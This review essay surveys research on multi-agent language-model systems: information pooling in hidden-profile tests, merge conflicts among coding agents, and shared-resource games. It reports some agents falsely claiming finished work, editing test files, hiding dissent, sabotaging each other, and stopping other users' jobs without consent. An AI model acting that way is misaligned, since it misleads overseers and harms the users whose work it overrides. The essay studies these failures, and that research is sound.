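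An observer who can't intervene has weaker ways to measure whether agents use each other's messages. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received, but the prediction can succeed merely because sender and receiver are reacting to the same thing. With language models, researchers can intervene by replacing a message with one from a different case. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) makes controlled comparisons of this kind for models that exchange internal numerical states instead of text, and separates the effect of getting any message from the effect of its content. Similar overall results can come from quite different mixtures of these two effects.

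Tests based on actions also miss some listening, such as when an agent considers a message and then rejects it. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) counts this as listening, which seems right because rejecting a message is sometimes the best response.

None of these measures tests whether messages are true. An agent that always announces the opposite of what it will do has perfect speaker consistency. To measure truth, an experimenter has to compare each claim with a record of what the sender saw or did. To measure timeliness, the experimenter has to compare when the message arrived with when the decision it bears on was made. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, a listener chose between options such as travel routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually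 contradicted honest reports. As the lying increased, the company's Mythos 5 model still made the right choice about 85% of the time, while its Sonnet models fell to 62%.

An agent's message can be true and timely but still useless to other agents. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent can honestly report a 50% chance of a match whatever it has seen, so the mutual information between its report and its observation is zero. In the paper's experiment with more detailed orders, pooling such probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sharing the specifications themselves gave it in all 60.

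### The hidden-profile test

The standard test of whether a group pools its knowledge is the hidden profile, which Stasser and Titus introduced to social psychology in 1985. Each member gets some facts that everyone has and some that no one else has. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when members combine their private facts. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives a real case with a similar structure. According to the commission that investigated the 9/11 attacks, several agencies each held clues to the plot beforehand, but none put them all together.

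For a small example, let three agents choose between software libraries A and B, and let every fact count equally.

| Fact | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A runs faster | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | A |
| A has better documentation | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | A |
| B's licence allows commercial use | ✓ | | | B |
| B works with the existing database | | ✓ | | B |
| B still gets security updates | | | ✓ | B |

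Each agent starts with the same two reasons for A and a different one for B, so all three would vote for A without discussion. A single agent with all five facts would choose B. Partial sharing doesn't help much. If only agent 1 reveals its private fact, agents 2 and 3 become undecided and agent 1 still prefers A. If agent 2 then reveals its fact, agent 3 prefers B, but the other two are undecided. Even after every agent has shared all its facts, A wins by six to three if the agents count mentions instead of facts.

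Researchers compare the group's accuracy after discussion with the accuracy of one agent that has all the facts from the start. Without that comparison, a failure might only mean that the problem was too hard. They also measure accuracy before discussion. It should be low, because otherwise members could succeed without sharing.

Human groups do badly on this test. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a 2012 meta-analysis which found that groups talked far more about facts they all knew than about private ones, and were much less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had full information. Some of this is deliberate, because sharing everything takes time and effort. According to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), people are also more likely to mention facts that support the option they already favour.

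### How groups of language models do

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. They wrote three themselves, adapted five from human studies, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if, before any discussion, GPT-4.1 agents solved it at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with a partial set. In one of the handwritten tasks, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact looks decisive by itself, and the agents don't know that their information differs.

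Anthropic's experiment had groups of four agents choose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 episodes per model. A group succeeded if the better option won a majority of its votes.

| Group | Accuracy after discussion | One member with all the facts |
|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks (Li and colleagues) | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, the same three tasks (Li and colleagues) | 23.3% | 73.3% |
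| Average of 15 models, 65 tasks (Li and colleagues) | 30.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, 65 tasks (Li and colleagues) | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | about 85% | near 100% |
| Other Claude models (Anthropic) | 17–36% | near 100% |

Dividing the gain from discussion by the gain that full information would have brought makes it easier to compare groups with different abilities. On the three tasks that both people and GPT-4.1 agents attempted, this ratio was 54% for people and 31% for the agents. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, it was 59% on the full set of tasks.

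In Anthropic's experiment, four agents voting at random would give the better option at least three votes in 31% of episodes. Most of the lower-scoring groups did no better than this, even after discussion, although a single agent with the same facts almost never failed. The result for Mythos 5 shows that this isn't a fixed limit of language models. Anthropic reports that more intelligent models perform better, but Li and colleagues found that neither model size nor individual accuracy reliably predicted how well a group would do, at least among models of 2025.

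When Li and colleagues added everything each agent knew to its first message, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and that of Gemini-2.5-Flash groups from 17.3% to 98.2%. These agents could therefore combine the facts once they had them. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their accuracy to only 46.7% on the three handwritten tasks. It worked better to have each agent state one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarise the evidence before voting. This raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups to 80% on the 18 tasks, even though the agents weren't told that their information differed.

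GPT-4.1 groups did best with 15 rounds of discussion and worse with 20. The benefit of discussion was also smaller in larger groups, falling from 35 percentage points in groups of three to less than one point in groups of seven. However, the larger groups had different tasks, and there were only five tasks at each size.

### What coding agents say to each other

In a hidden-profile test, the facts exist before the conversation starts, but agents that write software together also have to tell each other about work they are still doing. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents add compatible features to separate copies of the same program, and compared pairs that could send messages with pairs that could not.

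The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication. In four of the five models, talking significantly reduced merge conflicts, which arise when two sets of changes overlap and software cannot simply join them. But it didn't significantly raise the rate of joint success in any of them. For GPT-5 agents, talking raised the merge success rate under a standard merge from 13.9% to 20.4%. After automatic tools resolved the remaining overlaps, the rate was 27.9% whether or not the agents had talked, so the messages mostly prevented problems that a tool could have fixed afterwards.

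The messages suggest why. In one case, two agents were extending a function that sorts items into groups. They exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit which lines. One agent was adding an option to distinguish capital from small letters, which was supposed to be off by default. The other reported it as on. Neither noticed the mistake, and the task failed. Khatua and colleagues call this a success at spatial coordination, because the agents agreed where to write, but a failure at semantic coordination, because they hadn't agreed what the code should do.

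Pairs that sent a plan in the first turn had merge conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. This is a correlation, so early planning may partly be a sign of an agent that was doing well anyway, but the difference held at seven of eight difficulty levels.

Some messages were false. One agent promised to add two parameters to a function and later reported that it had added both, but the merged code contained only one. Its partner couldn't check because it couldn't see the first agent's copy of the program. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause. In 42%, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing and its partner carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent failed to keep a commitment or to make one that its partner could verify. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as questions that got no answer. These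 categories roughly correspond to failing to use a message, sending a false one, and failing to send one. Failures to use a message were the most common, although the sample is small and assigning a cause takes some interpretation.

Broken commitments are poor evidence of conflict here, because the features were compatible and neither agent stood to gain from misleading the other. Counting false promises as hostile acts would overstate the conflict within these pairs.

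### When sharing and cooperation come apart

A group can still make the wrong decision after its agents share everything they know. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) used HiddenBench discussions in which every agent stated all its facts, then gave a final decision-maker different selections of those facts. With a small Qwen model as the decision-maker, the choice was correct about 70% of the time with all the facts, 91% with only the facts that had been private, and 6% with only those every agent had from the start. Leaving out the facts every agent had from the start improved the decision, even though they were true and relevant. Li and colleagues' finding that full disclosure nearly solves these tasks may therefore depend on having a stronger model read the facts.

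Private facts are the useful ones in a hidden profile by design, so their usefulness there doesn't show that they deserve more weight in general. Imel and colleagues built a second set of tasks that kept the facts the same but varied who held them, so that the misleading facts were sometimes the private ones. On these tasks, keeping the least widely held facts was no better on average than keeping a random selection. They also found that models gave extra weight to a fact when labels attributed it to many agents, the trap in the library example. Removing the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points in the usual hidden-profile arrangement. When agents discussed the tasks freely, a decision-maker with the full transcript did worse than one with no notes.

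*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the data for computational problems, such as finding the largest of many numbers, among 2 to 100 agents. With GPT-OSS-120B, even two agents had a success rate 15% to 49% lower than that of one agent that held all the data. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often acquire enough information but fail to combine it. Part of their evidence is that the score for partly correct answers was well above the rate of fully correct ones. This supports the conclusion but doesn't establish it, because an agent can give a partly correct answer without having received all the information it needs.

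Chu and Shen test this more directly by checking which facts reach the other agent. They gave one agent a manual with 1,024 yes-or-no entries and had it send the whole manual, in a compact code, to another agent that needed one entry. The receiver found the right answer in 22 of 25 cases. With more room to reason, it succeeded in all 25, so the message had been complete.

Agents may also go along with a majority that is wrong. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, measured this by asking each agent for its answer twice, once in the discussion and once separately, with a promise that nobody would see the answer. They don't claim the second answer is what the model really believes, but they can at least observe whether the two answers differ. The withholding rate, *c*, is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority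 states the majority's answer in public.

Their model of a discussion has two other quantities. When an agent withholds, its private answer moves to the majority's with probability *a*. When agents do see dissent, γ is the net rate at which they move to the right answer. A small minority with the right answer then changes each round by a factor of

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ

If *c* is the share of disagreements that agents hide, a minority with the right answer loses *ca* of its members to the majority and gains (1 − *c*)γ by speaking up, so it grows only if *c* is below γ/(γ + *a*). With *a* at 0.5 and γ at 0.6, the values in one of the paper's simulations, the truth can spread as long as agents hide fewer than about 55% of their disagreements. This assumes that an agent that reconsiders is more likely to end up right than wrong. Otherwise γ is negative and speaking up doesn't help the truth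 spread.

In hidden-profile tests of nine models, discussion helped less as withholding rose further above the threshold. In a follow-up with four models, forcing agents to state their private answers helped only one model, because the others already gave much the same answers in public and in private. Models that reason before answering withheld less, but their private answers shifted more readily to the majority's. They also tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. Turning reasoning off made discussion more useful.

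Li and colleagues made one agent in a group of four deliberately contrary. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% on three tasks, but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89% to 31%. Disagreement helps a group that settles too early but harms one that already pools its facts well.

Sharing less can help the group. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent held a manual of 16 or 64 entries and could send only 64 tokens, or short pieces of text. When it sent as many entries as would fit, the receiver answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the receiver first asked for the entry it needed, it answered all 100 correctly. The manual holder shared far less in the second case, so counting the facts it passed on would make it look like a worse partner.

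A principal can also want its agent to withhold information. An agent buying a house shouldn't tell the seller's agent the most its client would pay. Hidden-profile tests leave out such cases because every member is supposed to want the same correct answer, so a low score on one indicates a coordination failure. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent may instead withhold information because their principals' interests conflict, and each may be serving its own principal well.

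## How often do agents with compatible tasks spoil each other's work?

Agents writing separate parts of one program usually have compatible goals, unlike a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, yet they often break each other's work. Software is a convenient setting for counting how often this happens. Each agent typically changes its own copy of the program, and a version-control system such as Git merges the copies afterwards. Git also records who changed each line, and automated tests show whether the merged program works.

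Task interference, meaning damage that one agent's work does to another's, takes four main forms in this setting.

| Form | What happens | How an observer detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Textual conflict | Two agents change the same block of lines | Git can't merge the changes by itself |
| Semantic conflict | The changes merge cleanly but don't work together | Tests pass with each change alone and fail with both |
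| Duplicated work | Two agents build the same thing | A person or a model compares their code and messages |
| Overwritten work | One agent replaces what another wrote | The file's history shows whose lines disappeared |

Programmers call the first two "conflicts" whether or not anyone's interests differ. One mistake can also fit several rows. In a CooperBench run that Khatua and colleagues describe, an agent adding a pattern for recognising identification codes warned its partner not to add one too, but the partner did. The merged program kept the partner's version, which left out the curly braces around the code, and the tests failed.

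Git finds textual conflicts automatically, but finding duplicated work takes judgement. Khatua and colleagues had GPT-5 label the failed runs, and its labels matched those of human experts in 48 of 50 cases. They counted a run as a coordination failure only if the agents' conversation gave evidence of one, and otherwise attributed the failure to an ordinary bug. This rule avoids mistaking bad code for poor coordination, but it can miss interference that the agents never discussed.

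### Two features, two agents

CooperBench has 652 tasks, each made up of two features. Khatua and colleagues started from 34 real changes to 12 open-source code libraries and wrote related features around each one, for a total of 199. To check that the features in each set were compatible, they wrote a single solution containing all of them and confirmed that it passed all the tests. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, but in 77.3% of the tasks the two reference solutions conflict unless someone adjusts them.

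Each agent sees only its own feature and can take up to 100 actions. The researchers then merge the two agents' copies of the program, using a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation. The agents may divide the work however they choose, but they succeed only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. As a baseline, one agent gets both features.

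| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 0.60 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 0.68 |

Retention is the share of a single agent's success that remains when two agents split the job, adjusted for difficulty. The researchers plot success against difficulty for one agent and for two, then divide the area under the two-agent curve by the area under the one-agent curve. The weakest model has the highest retention, probably because it had so little success to lose. The ratio is more informative for the first three models. Among those, MiniMax-M2 lost far more than its coding ability would suggest.

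Interference accounts for only part of the difference between the columns. A single agent knows both specifications and can test the combined program before it finishes, while neither member of a pair can. The comparison therefore measures the full effect of dividing a job between agents that can't see each other's code, including the lost chance to catch mistakes.

Agents seem to spoil each other's work more as their number grows. On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each agent adds another feature that has to pass. But if every feature had the same independent chance of passing, the two-agent rate would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four, well above the observed rates.

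### Scores for later models

All five of those models date from 2025. CooperBench (2026), a project report on the full set of tasks, gives newer results for GPT-5.5. One agent succeeded on 56% of tasks and two agents on 51%, a gap of about 5 percentage points, compared with 20 for GPT-5. Two agents were slightly faster, with a median time of 3 minutes 26 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for one. Teams with a lead agent, a shared task list and a shared notepad took a little over 4 minutes but succeeded on 61 to 62% of tasks, more than a single agent.

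Better models explain only part of the difference. The newer pairs also shared a Git store, an option described in CooperBench's documentation that lets agents fetch and merge each other's changes while they work. The pairs in the original experiment could coordinate only by sending messages.

In some later tests, agents still completed far fewer tasks when they split the work. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 47 of the tasks, one Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed 26 and a pair completed 13. Pairs completed 28 with the paper's own system, which lets agents turn recurring problems into rules that the software enforces. One rule requires a review against current test results before anyone merges a change to a shared interface.

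Du and colleagues also audited the benchmark and excluded 183 of the 652 tasks, mostly because the hidden tests checked for something the instructions didn't clearly ask for. For example, a test that affects 11 tasks accepts only the exact error message "Editing failed". On the remaining 469 tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate is 66% for one agent, 59% for two and 74% for a team with a lead. The researchers had a stake in the exclusions, which took their own system from roughly level with the led team to nearly five points ahead. But the other three arrangements rank in the same order with or without the excluded tasks, so flawed tests don't explain why pairs do worse than single agents.

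### Failures that appear only in combination

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, distinguish failures in a merged program caused by a change that was already faulty from those that arise only when changes are combined. In their example, one agent speeds up a shop's price service by caching recent prices, and makes the existing update function clear a price from the cache whenever that price changes. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Both changes work alone and they merge cleanly, but the new function doesn't clear the cache, so a price can fall from 100 to 80 in the database while customers still see 100.

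To measure interference, the researchers run the same tests on each change alone and on the merged program. They then count the tests that fail on the merged program but pass with each change alone. If the merged program fails five tests and two of those also fail with one of the changes alone, the count is three. One defect can cause several tests to fail, so the count doesn't measure how serious the damage is.

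Measuring interference requires running the same tests on each change alone and on the merged program. At first, Xia and colleagues ran only a task's own tests on each change alone, but ran both tasks' tests on the merged program. A change that broke the other task's tests by itself therefore seemed to cause harm only when combined with the other change. Some agents had also edited the test files. After the researchers corrected both problems, nearly all the apparent interference disappeared. It appeared in only one of 834 runs on 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a widely used web framework.

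They then built tasks in which a clash was very likely. A scripted change renamed one of 12 Django functions, gave it a new required input or altered the type of its result, while a GPT-5.5 agent wrote code that relied on the old version. Interference occurred in 105 of 108 runs.

Neither 1 in 834 nor 97% estimates how often interference occurs in ordinary work. The real Django changes had already been through human review, and their developers may have made them compatible along the way. In the constructed tasks, the agent had to use the function that was changing. CooperBench, whose designers deliberately chose overlapping features, lies somewhere between these extremes. Xia and colleagues note that a realistic estimate would need records of agents working in parallel before anyone reviews or repairs the results. For now, a rate of interference is hard to interpret unless we know how closely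 the tasks depend on each other.

Using the same model and settings may not be enough to make measurements repeatable. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) analyses 1,902 coding runs. With the model and settings unchanged, repeating a task distributed among agents gave incompatible measurements, whereas repeating a task with a chain of steps gave almost the same ones.

### Warnings, plans and assignments

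If agents interfere because they don't know what the others are doing, telling them should help, but the content of the message matters. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) compares three conditions on the NP-Bench benchmark. In the first, agents work without coordination. In the second, software detects that a teammate has changed something relevant and sends a vague warning that the teammate may be editing it. In the third, a planner acts before any agent starts.

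The planner needs a list of the files each job will change and the interfaces it will use. It puts jobs in the same batch only if they change different files, and it merges a changed interface before the code that depends on it. In a simulation of nine scenarios, the merged program worked in one scenario without coordination, with 13 merge conflicts in total across the nine. It worked in four scenarios with detection, with 12 conflicts, and in all nine with planning, with no conflicts. Detection did as well as planning when jobs ran one after another, but when they ran at the same time, its warnings came after the damage was done. The planner's perfect score is nearly guaranteed by the design, because simulated agents always follow the plan and jobs that change different files can't make conflicting edits to the same file.

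Muku also tested real agents, since they might ignore the plan. One agent renamed an invoice field and changed its unit from dollars to cents, while another wrote code to add up invoices. With Claude Opus 4.8, the merged program worked in none of 15 runs without coordination, none with a warning and all 15 with a plan. The plan also raised the success rate from 0% to 100% for GPT-5-Codex, in five runs per condition, and from 0% to 60% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a separate test, all five agents stayed out of a file that the plan had assigned to another agent.

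Unlike the warning, the plan also told the second agent exactly what the new field would be. Muku acknowledges that the experiment therefore can't show whether agents benefited from getting information earlier or from getting more of it. The experiment also relied on a person to list the files and interfaces correctly, which is much harder in a large project.

Computer scientists have long dealt with similar problems in distributed systems, where many machines work on shared data without a common memory or clock. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) applied methods from that field to teams of up to five agents. Each team had 20 small programming jobs, such as parts of a mathematics library. In some teams, every agent received its jobs in advance, while in others the agents chose their own jobs and discussed who would do what.

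The researchers counted three kinds of error in the teams that organised themselves. Agents edited the same file at the same time, and one silently erased the other's work. They overwrote files that a teammate had written in an earlier round. They started jobs before the work those jobs depended on was ready. The self-organised teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned jobs. The count covers tests run during the work, and agents may have fixed some failures later.

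Slow progress isn't always a sign of interference, because some jobs have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing, gives the greatest possible gain in speed for *s* workers:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the fraction of the work that they can do in parallel. Five agents can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one if *p* is 0.9, but only 1.2 times as fast if *p* is 0.2. An observer should therefore compare a team with this limit and not with a fivefold gain. Across all the tasks and team sizes, teams with assigned jobs had a median speed of 1.36 times that of a single agent. Teams that organised themselves had a median of 0.88, so they were typically slower than one agent alone.

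Fixed assignments make a team wait longer for its slowest member. In each round, the slowest agent finished a median of 2.6 seconds after the average when jobs were assigned, and 1.4 seconds after it when agents could pick up whatever was left. Dividing up the files also doesn't determine who is responsible for how the parts fit together. *When Agents Coordinate* describes a failure in which the work depended on a convention at the boundary between two agents' parts, and neither agent was responsible for it.

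### Avoiding collisions by staying apart

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments included a much larger and less defined project. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. The agents had a forum and a shared code repository, where they submitted pull requests, which are proposals to change the main version of the code.

Anthropic tracked the share of pull requests merged into the main version and how much agents worked on the same files. To measure this overlap for an agent, it took the proportion of each of the agent's files that other agents wrote, then averaged these proportions, weighting each by the agent's own share of the file. An agent that shared no files would score 0, while one that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9)/(0.9 + 0.1), or 0.18.

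Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, and abandoned many of them after they conflicted with others. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes. None of the groups produced a good game, so even the Sonnet 5 result is evidence of how agents combine their work, not of its quality.

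The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview groups were better at getting work merged than the older groups, partly because they gave up close collaboration. Working apart moves a group towards the simple groups on Queller and Strassmann's plane, but counting only collisions would make it look like better teamwork. An interference count therefore needs to be paired with a measure of shared work. Working apart can still be the right choice when a job divides easily.

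Some collisions happened because the agents were alike. In an early version of the experiment, all the agents ran on the same model and started at the same time, and 18 of 30 gave their branch, or separate line of work, the same name. Instructions about roles made little difference in the game experiment, even when they put one agent in charge. Assigned jobs did help in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment, probably because those agents received specific jobs with known dependencies, while a role such as "core programming" leaves agents to work out most of the division of work themselves.

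### Telling coordination failure from conflict

Interference between agents with compatible goals is a coordination failure, so it belongs on the cooperation axis, not the conflict axis. In nearly every CooperBench task, both agents can do everything they were asked to do. An agent that aims only to complete its own feature may be careless with its partner's, which shows a lack of cooperation rather than a conflict of interest.

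Biologists use harm as evidence of conflict. Queller and Strassmann classified the crustacean that destroys a fish's tongue as a parasite because of the damage it does, which is good evidence because natural selection has shaped the crustacean to live at the fish's expense. A coding agent that overwrites a function has no comparable history, and the damage may serve no one. Distinguishing conflict from coordination failure matters in practice because better information can prevent a coordination failure, but agents with opposed goals could use the same information to obstruct each other more effectively.

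One way to separate the two is to show each agent what the other is going to do, keep everything else the same, and count the damage again. Suppose two agents will succeed only if they use the same file format. Once one of them knows the other's choice, it will use the same format, and the mismatches disappear. Showing each of the two driverless cars the other's route doesn't remove their loss, because each prefers the motorway whatever the other does.

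Xia and colleagues ran a version of this test. In one set of tasks, they added four helper functions to Django and had a script change up to four of them while an agent wrote code that used them. An agent that couldn't see the changes caused an average of 2.5 new test failures. With an accurate message of about 130 tokens describing the finished changes, the average fell to 0.04. In a second set, based on real Django functions, a similar message rescued 89 of 108 runs. Missing information therefore caused nearly all of the damage in the first set and most of it in the second. These messages were complete and correct, but real agents would have to write theirs while the work was still changing.

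Damage that remains may have causes other than conflict. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in two of five runs even with a plan, and Muku traces those failures to poor execution, such as an incomplete change. Agents can also fail to use information they receive, which was the most common cause of failure among the CooperBench runs that Khatua and colleagues read by hand. Before attributing damage to conflict, an experimenter should check that a single agent with the same information can do both jobs.

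Even if the damage disappears, the agents' goals may still conflict. Agents with conflicting instructions can use what they learn about each other to negotiate. Some of Anthropic's agents reached a truce this way after sabotaging each other's work, although their instructions still conflicted. The test is therefore clearest when an agent can see the other's plan but can't negotiate over it.

A second test changes the agents' goals and keeps their information the same. If two agents do less damage when both are responsible for the whole result, their separate goals were part of the problem. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave all their agents the same 20 jobs to finish, and the agents still overwrote each other's files, so a difference in assigned goals can't explain the overwriting.

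Du and colleagues found three CooperBench tasks in which the two written specifications contradict each other, even though the benchmark's designers had checked that a joint solution passed the tests. In one, from an image-processing library, the first feature requires an image to keep its read-only status when a program saves it to a different file, but the second requires saving to turn that status off by default. Two agents could exchange complete plans and still be unable to satisfy both specifications, so their principals would have to decide which one takes priority.

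## What do agents do when resources are scarce or their instructions clash?

The two image-processing specifications gave their agents directly conflicting goals, because one could succeed only at the other's expense. Agents' goals also conflict when they need more of a resource than is available, such as money, computing time or appointments. In both situations, an experimenter knows in advance that the agents' interests differ and can measure how much conflict results.

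### Games about a shared resource

A commons is a resource that many people share and can use up, such as the fish in a lake. Each fisher gains by catching more, but if everyone does, the fish die out. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), researchers let agents learn by trial and error to harvest a commons. They scored each group on efficiency (the total yield), equality (how evenly the agents share it), sustainability (how well the resource lasts), and peace (how much time agents spend free of each other's attacks).

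*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adapted this approach to language models in a game called GovSim. In one version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons it never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months. A group can take half the stock each month without shrinking it, so a full lake supports a catch of 50 tons, or 10 per agent.

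The metrics are:

- survival time, the number of months the stock lasts, and survival rate, the share of runs that last all 12;
- total gain, an agent's catch over the whole run;
- efficiency, the group's catch as a share of the 600 tons that a full lake would yield in a year;
- equality, which is 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / (2*n* Σᵢ *R*ᵢ), where *R*ᵢ is agent *i*'s total gain and *n* is the number of agents;
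- over-usage, the share of catches above the sustainable threshold.

The models in the 2024 experiment are long out of date, but their scores show how the metrics behave.

| Metric | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with a greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 0% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Survival time (months) | 1.0 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Total gain per agent | 20.0 | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Efficiency | 16.7% | 55.0% | 31.3% |
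| Equality | 90.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |
| Over-usage | 38.7% | 10.8% | 15.7% |

Llama-3-70B agents used up the resource in the first month of every run, yet they scored over 90% on equality because they all helped deplete it. Over-usage has a different problem, which is that the paper's formula compares one agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group. If the formula is taken literally, five agents could each take 20 tons from a full lake, wiping out the fish, and still have an over-usage of zero.

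For most of the year, overfishing is a mistake even for a selfish agent. Suppose the lake is full and one agent takes 20 tons instead of 10. The remaining 40 tons grow back to only 80, so the sustainable catch falls from 10 tons per agent to 8. If everyone then keeps the stock steady, the greedy agent has gained 10 tons but loses 2 in every later month, which leaves it worse off if more than five months remain. The agents' interests diverge only towards the end of the year. Piatti and colleagues also concluded that most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of a large catch.

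Groups lasted significantly longer when agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes a version of the prompt that includes the threshold and a warning that the stock will shrink if everyone exceeds it. The prompt supplies missing arithmetic but may also work as a moral appeal, so the improvement doesn't fully establish whether agents had been taking too much because of miscalculation or greed.

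The greedy newcomer's interests differed from the group's because it was instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. After it joined a group of four agents at three months, total gain fell by nearly half. Equality had differed little between the good and bad groups, but here it fell by 23 points, although part of that drop may come from the newcomer's late start. In at least one run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

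Researchers still use GovSim, for example in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), and the problem persists with newer models. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation.

Scarcity can also leave every agent stuck, with none of them gaining. *DPBench* (2026) uses a standard puzzle from computing, in which diners sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each diner needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, they all wait forever for a second fork, which programmers call a deadlock. Groups of five agents deadlocked in 90% of runs. Three rounds of discussion beforehand cut the rate to 0%, but a single exchange of messages left it at 86.7%. Deadlock is a coordination failure because, even with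 too few forks, the diners can all eat by taking turns. Anthropic saw a similar failure when agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### One agent for each user

The fish in these games don't feed anyone. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that act for different users and share something those users need. They built 77 scenarios in four environments:

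- a shared budget, in which 4 to 16 researchers want to run more jobs overnight than they have tokens for (in one scenario, four users have jobs that need 288 million tokens and a budget of 100 million);
- a merge queue, in which four programmers want fixes included in a software release but there isn't time to test them all;
- a clinic with a full calendar, where each urgent booking displaces a routine patient, whom someone then has to rebook;
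- a personal assistant service, in which users share an order or a booking and one of them makes a specific request, such as having only a side dish.

All but the merge queue are part of MAMUBench, a benchmark of 74 scenarios. The researchers compared teams, in which each user has their own agent, with a single coordinator agent that serves everyone. They chose requests that current models can handle individually, so that any difference would come from coordination. Each pair of figures in the table gives Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second. All the teams in the table could exchange messages.

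| Environment | Measure of success | Team | Coordinator | Most effective fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | Share of the best possible value | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% | A leader told to rank jobs by value |
| Merge queue | Share of the best possible value | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% | Telling agents the order of priority and which fix to drop |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time, displaced patient rebooked | 70.5%, 65.3% | 84.3%, 74.2% | Stricter instructions about booking |
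| Personal assistant | Specific request honoured | About half the coordinator's rate | | Blocking checkout until the agent has read its messages, plus notes on the order and acknowledgements from owners |

Open hostility explains little of the loss in the shared-budget environment. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because the takeovers freed tokens for more valuable jobs, but the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk were worse off.

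Inactivity was a more serious problem. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once. In teams of sixteen, only 10% and 25% did. The researchers then added a leader with no jobs of its own. In some teams only the leader could change jobs, while in others it could only give advice. Teams with either kind of leader did better than leaderless teams at every size. Teams whose leader was instructed to rank jobs by value also beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight users. These results fit the explanation that nobody had taken responsibility for setting priorities.

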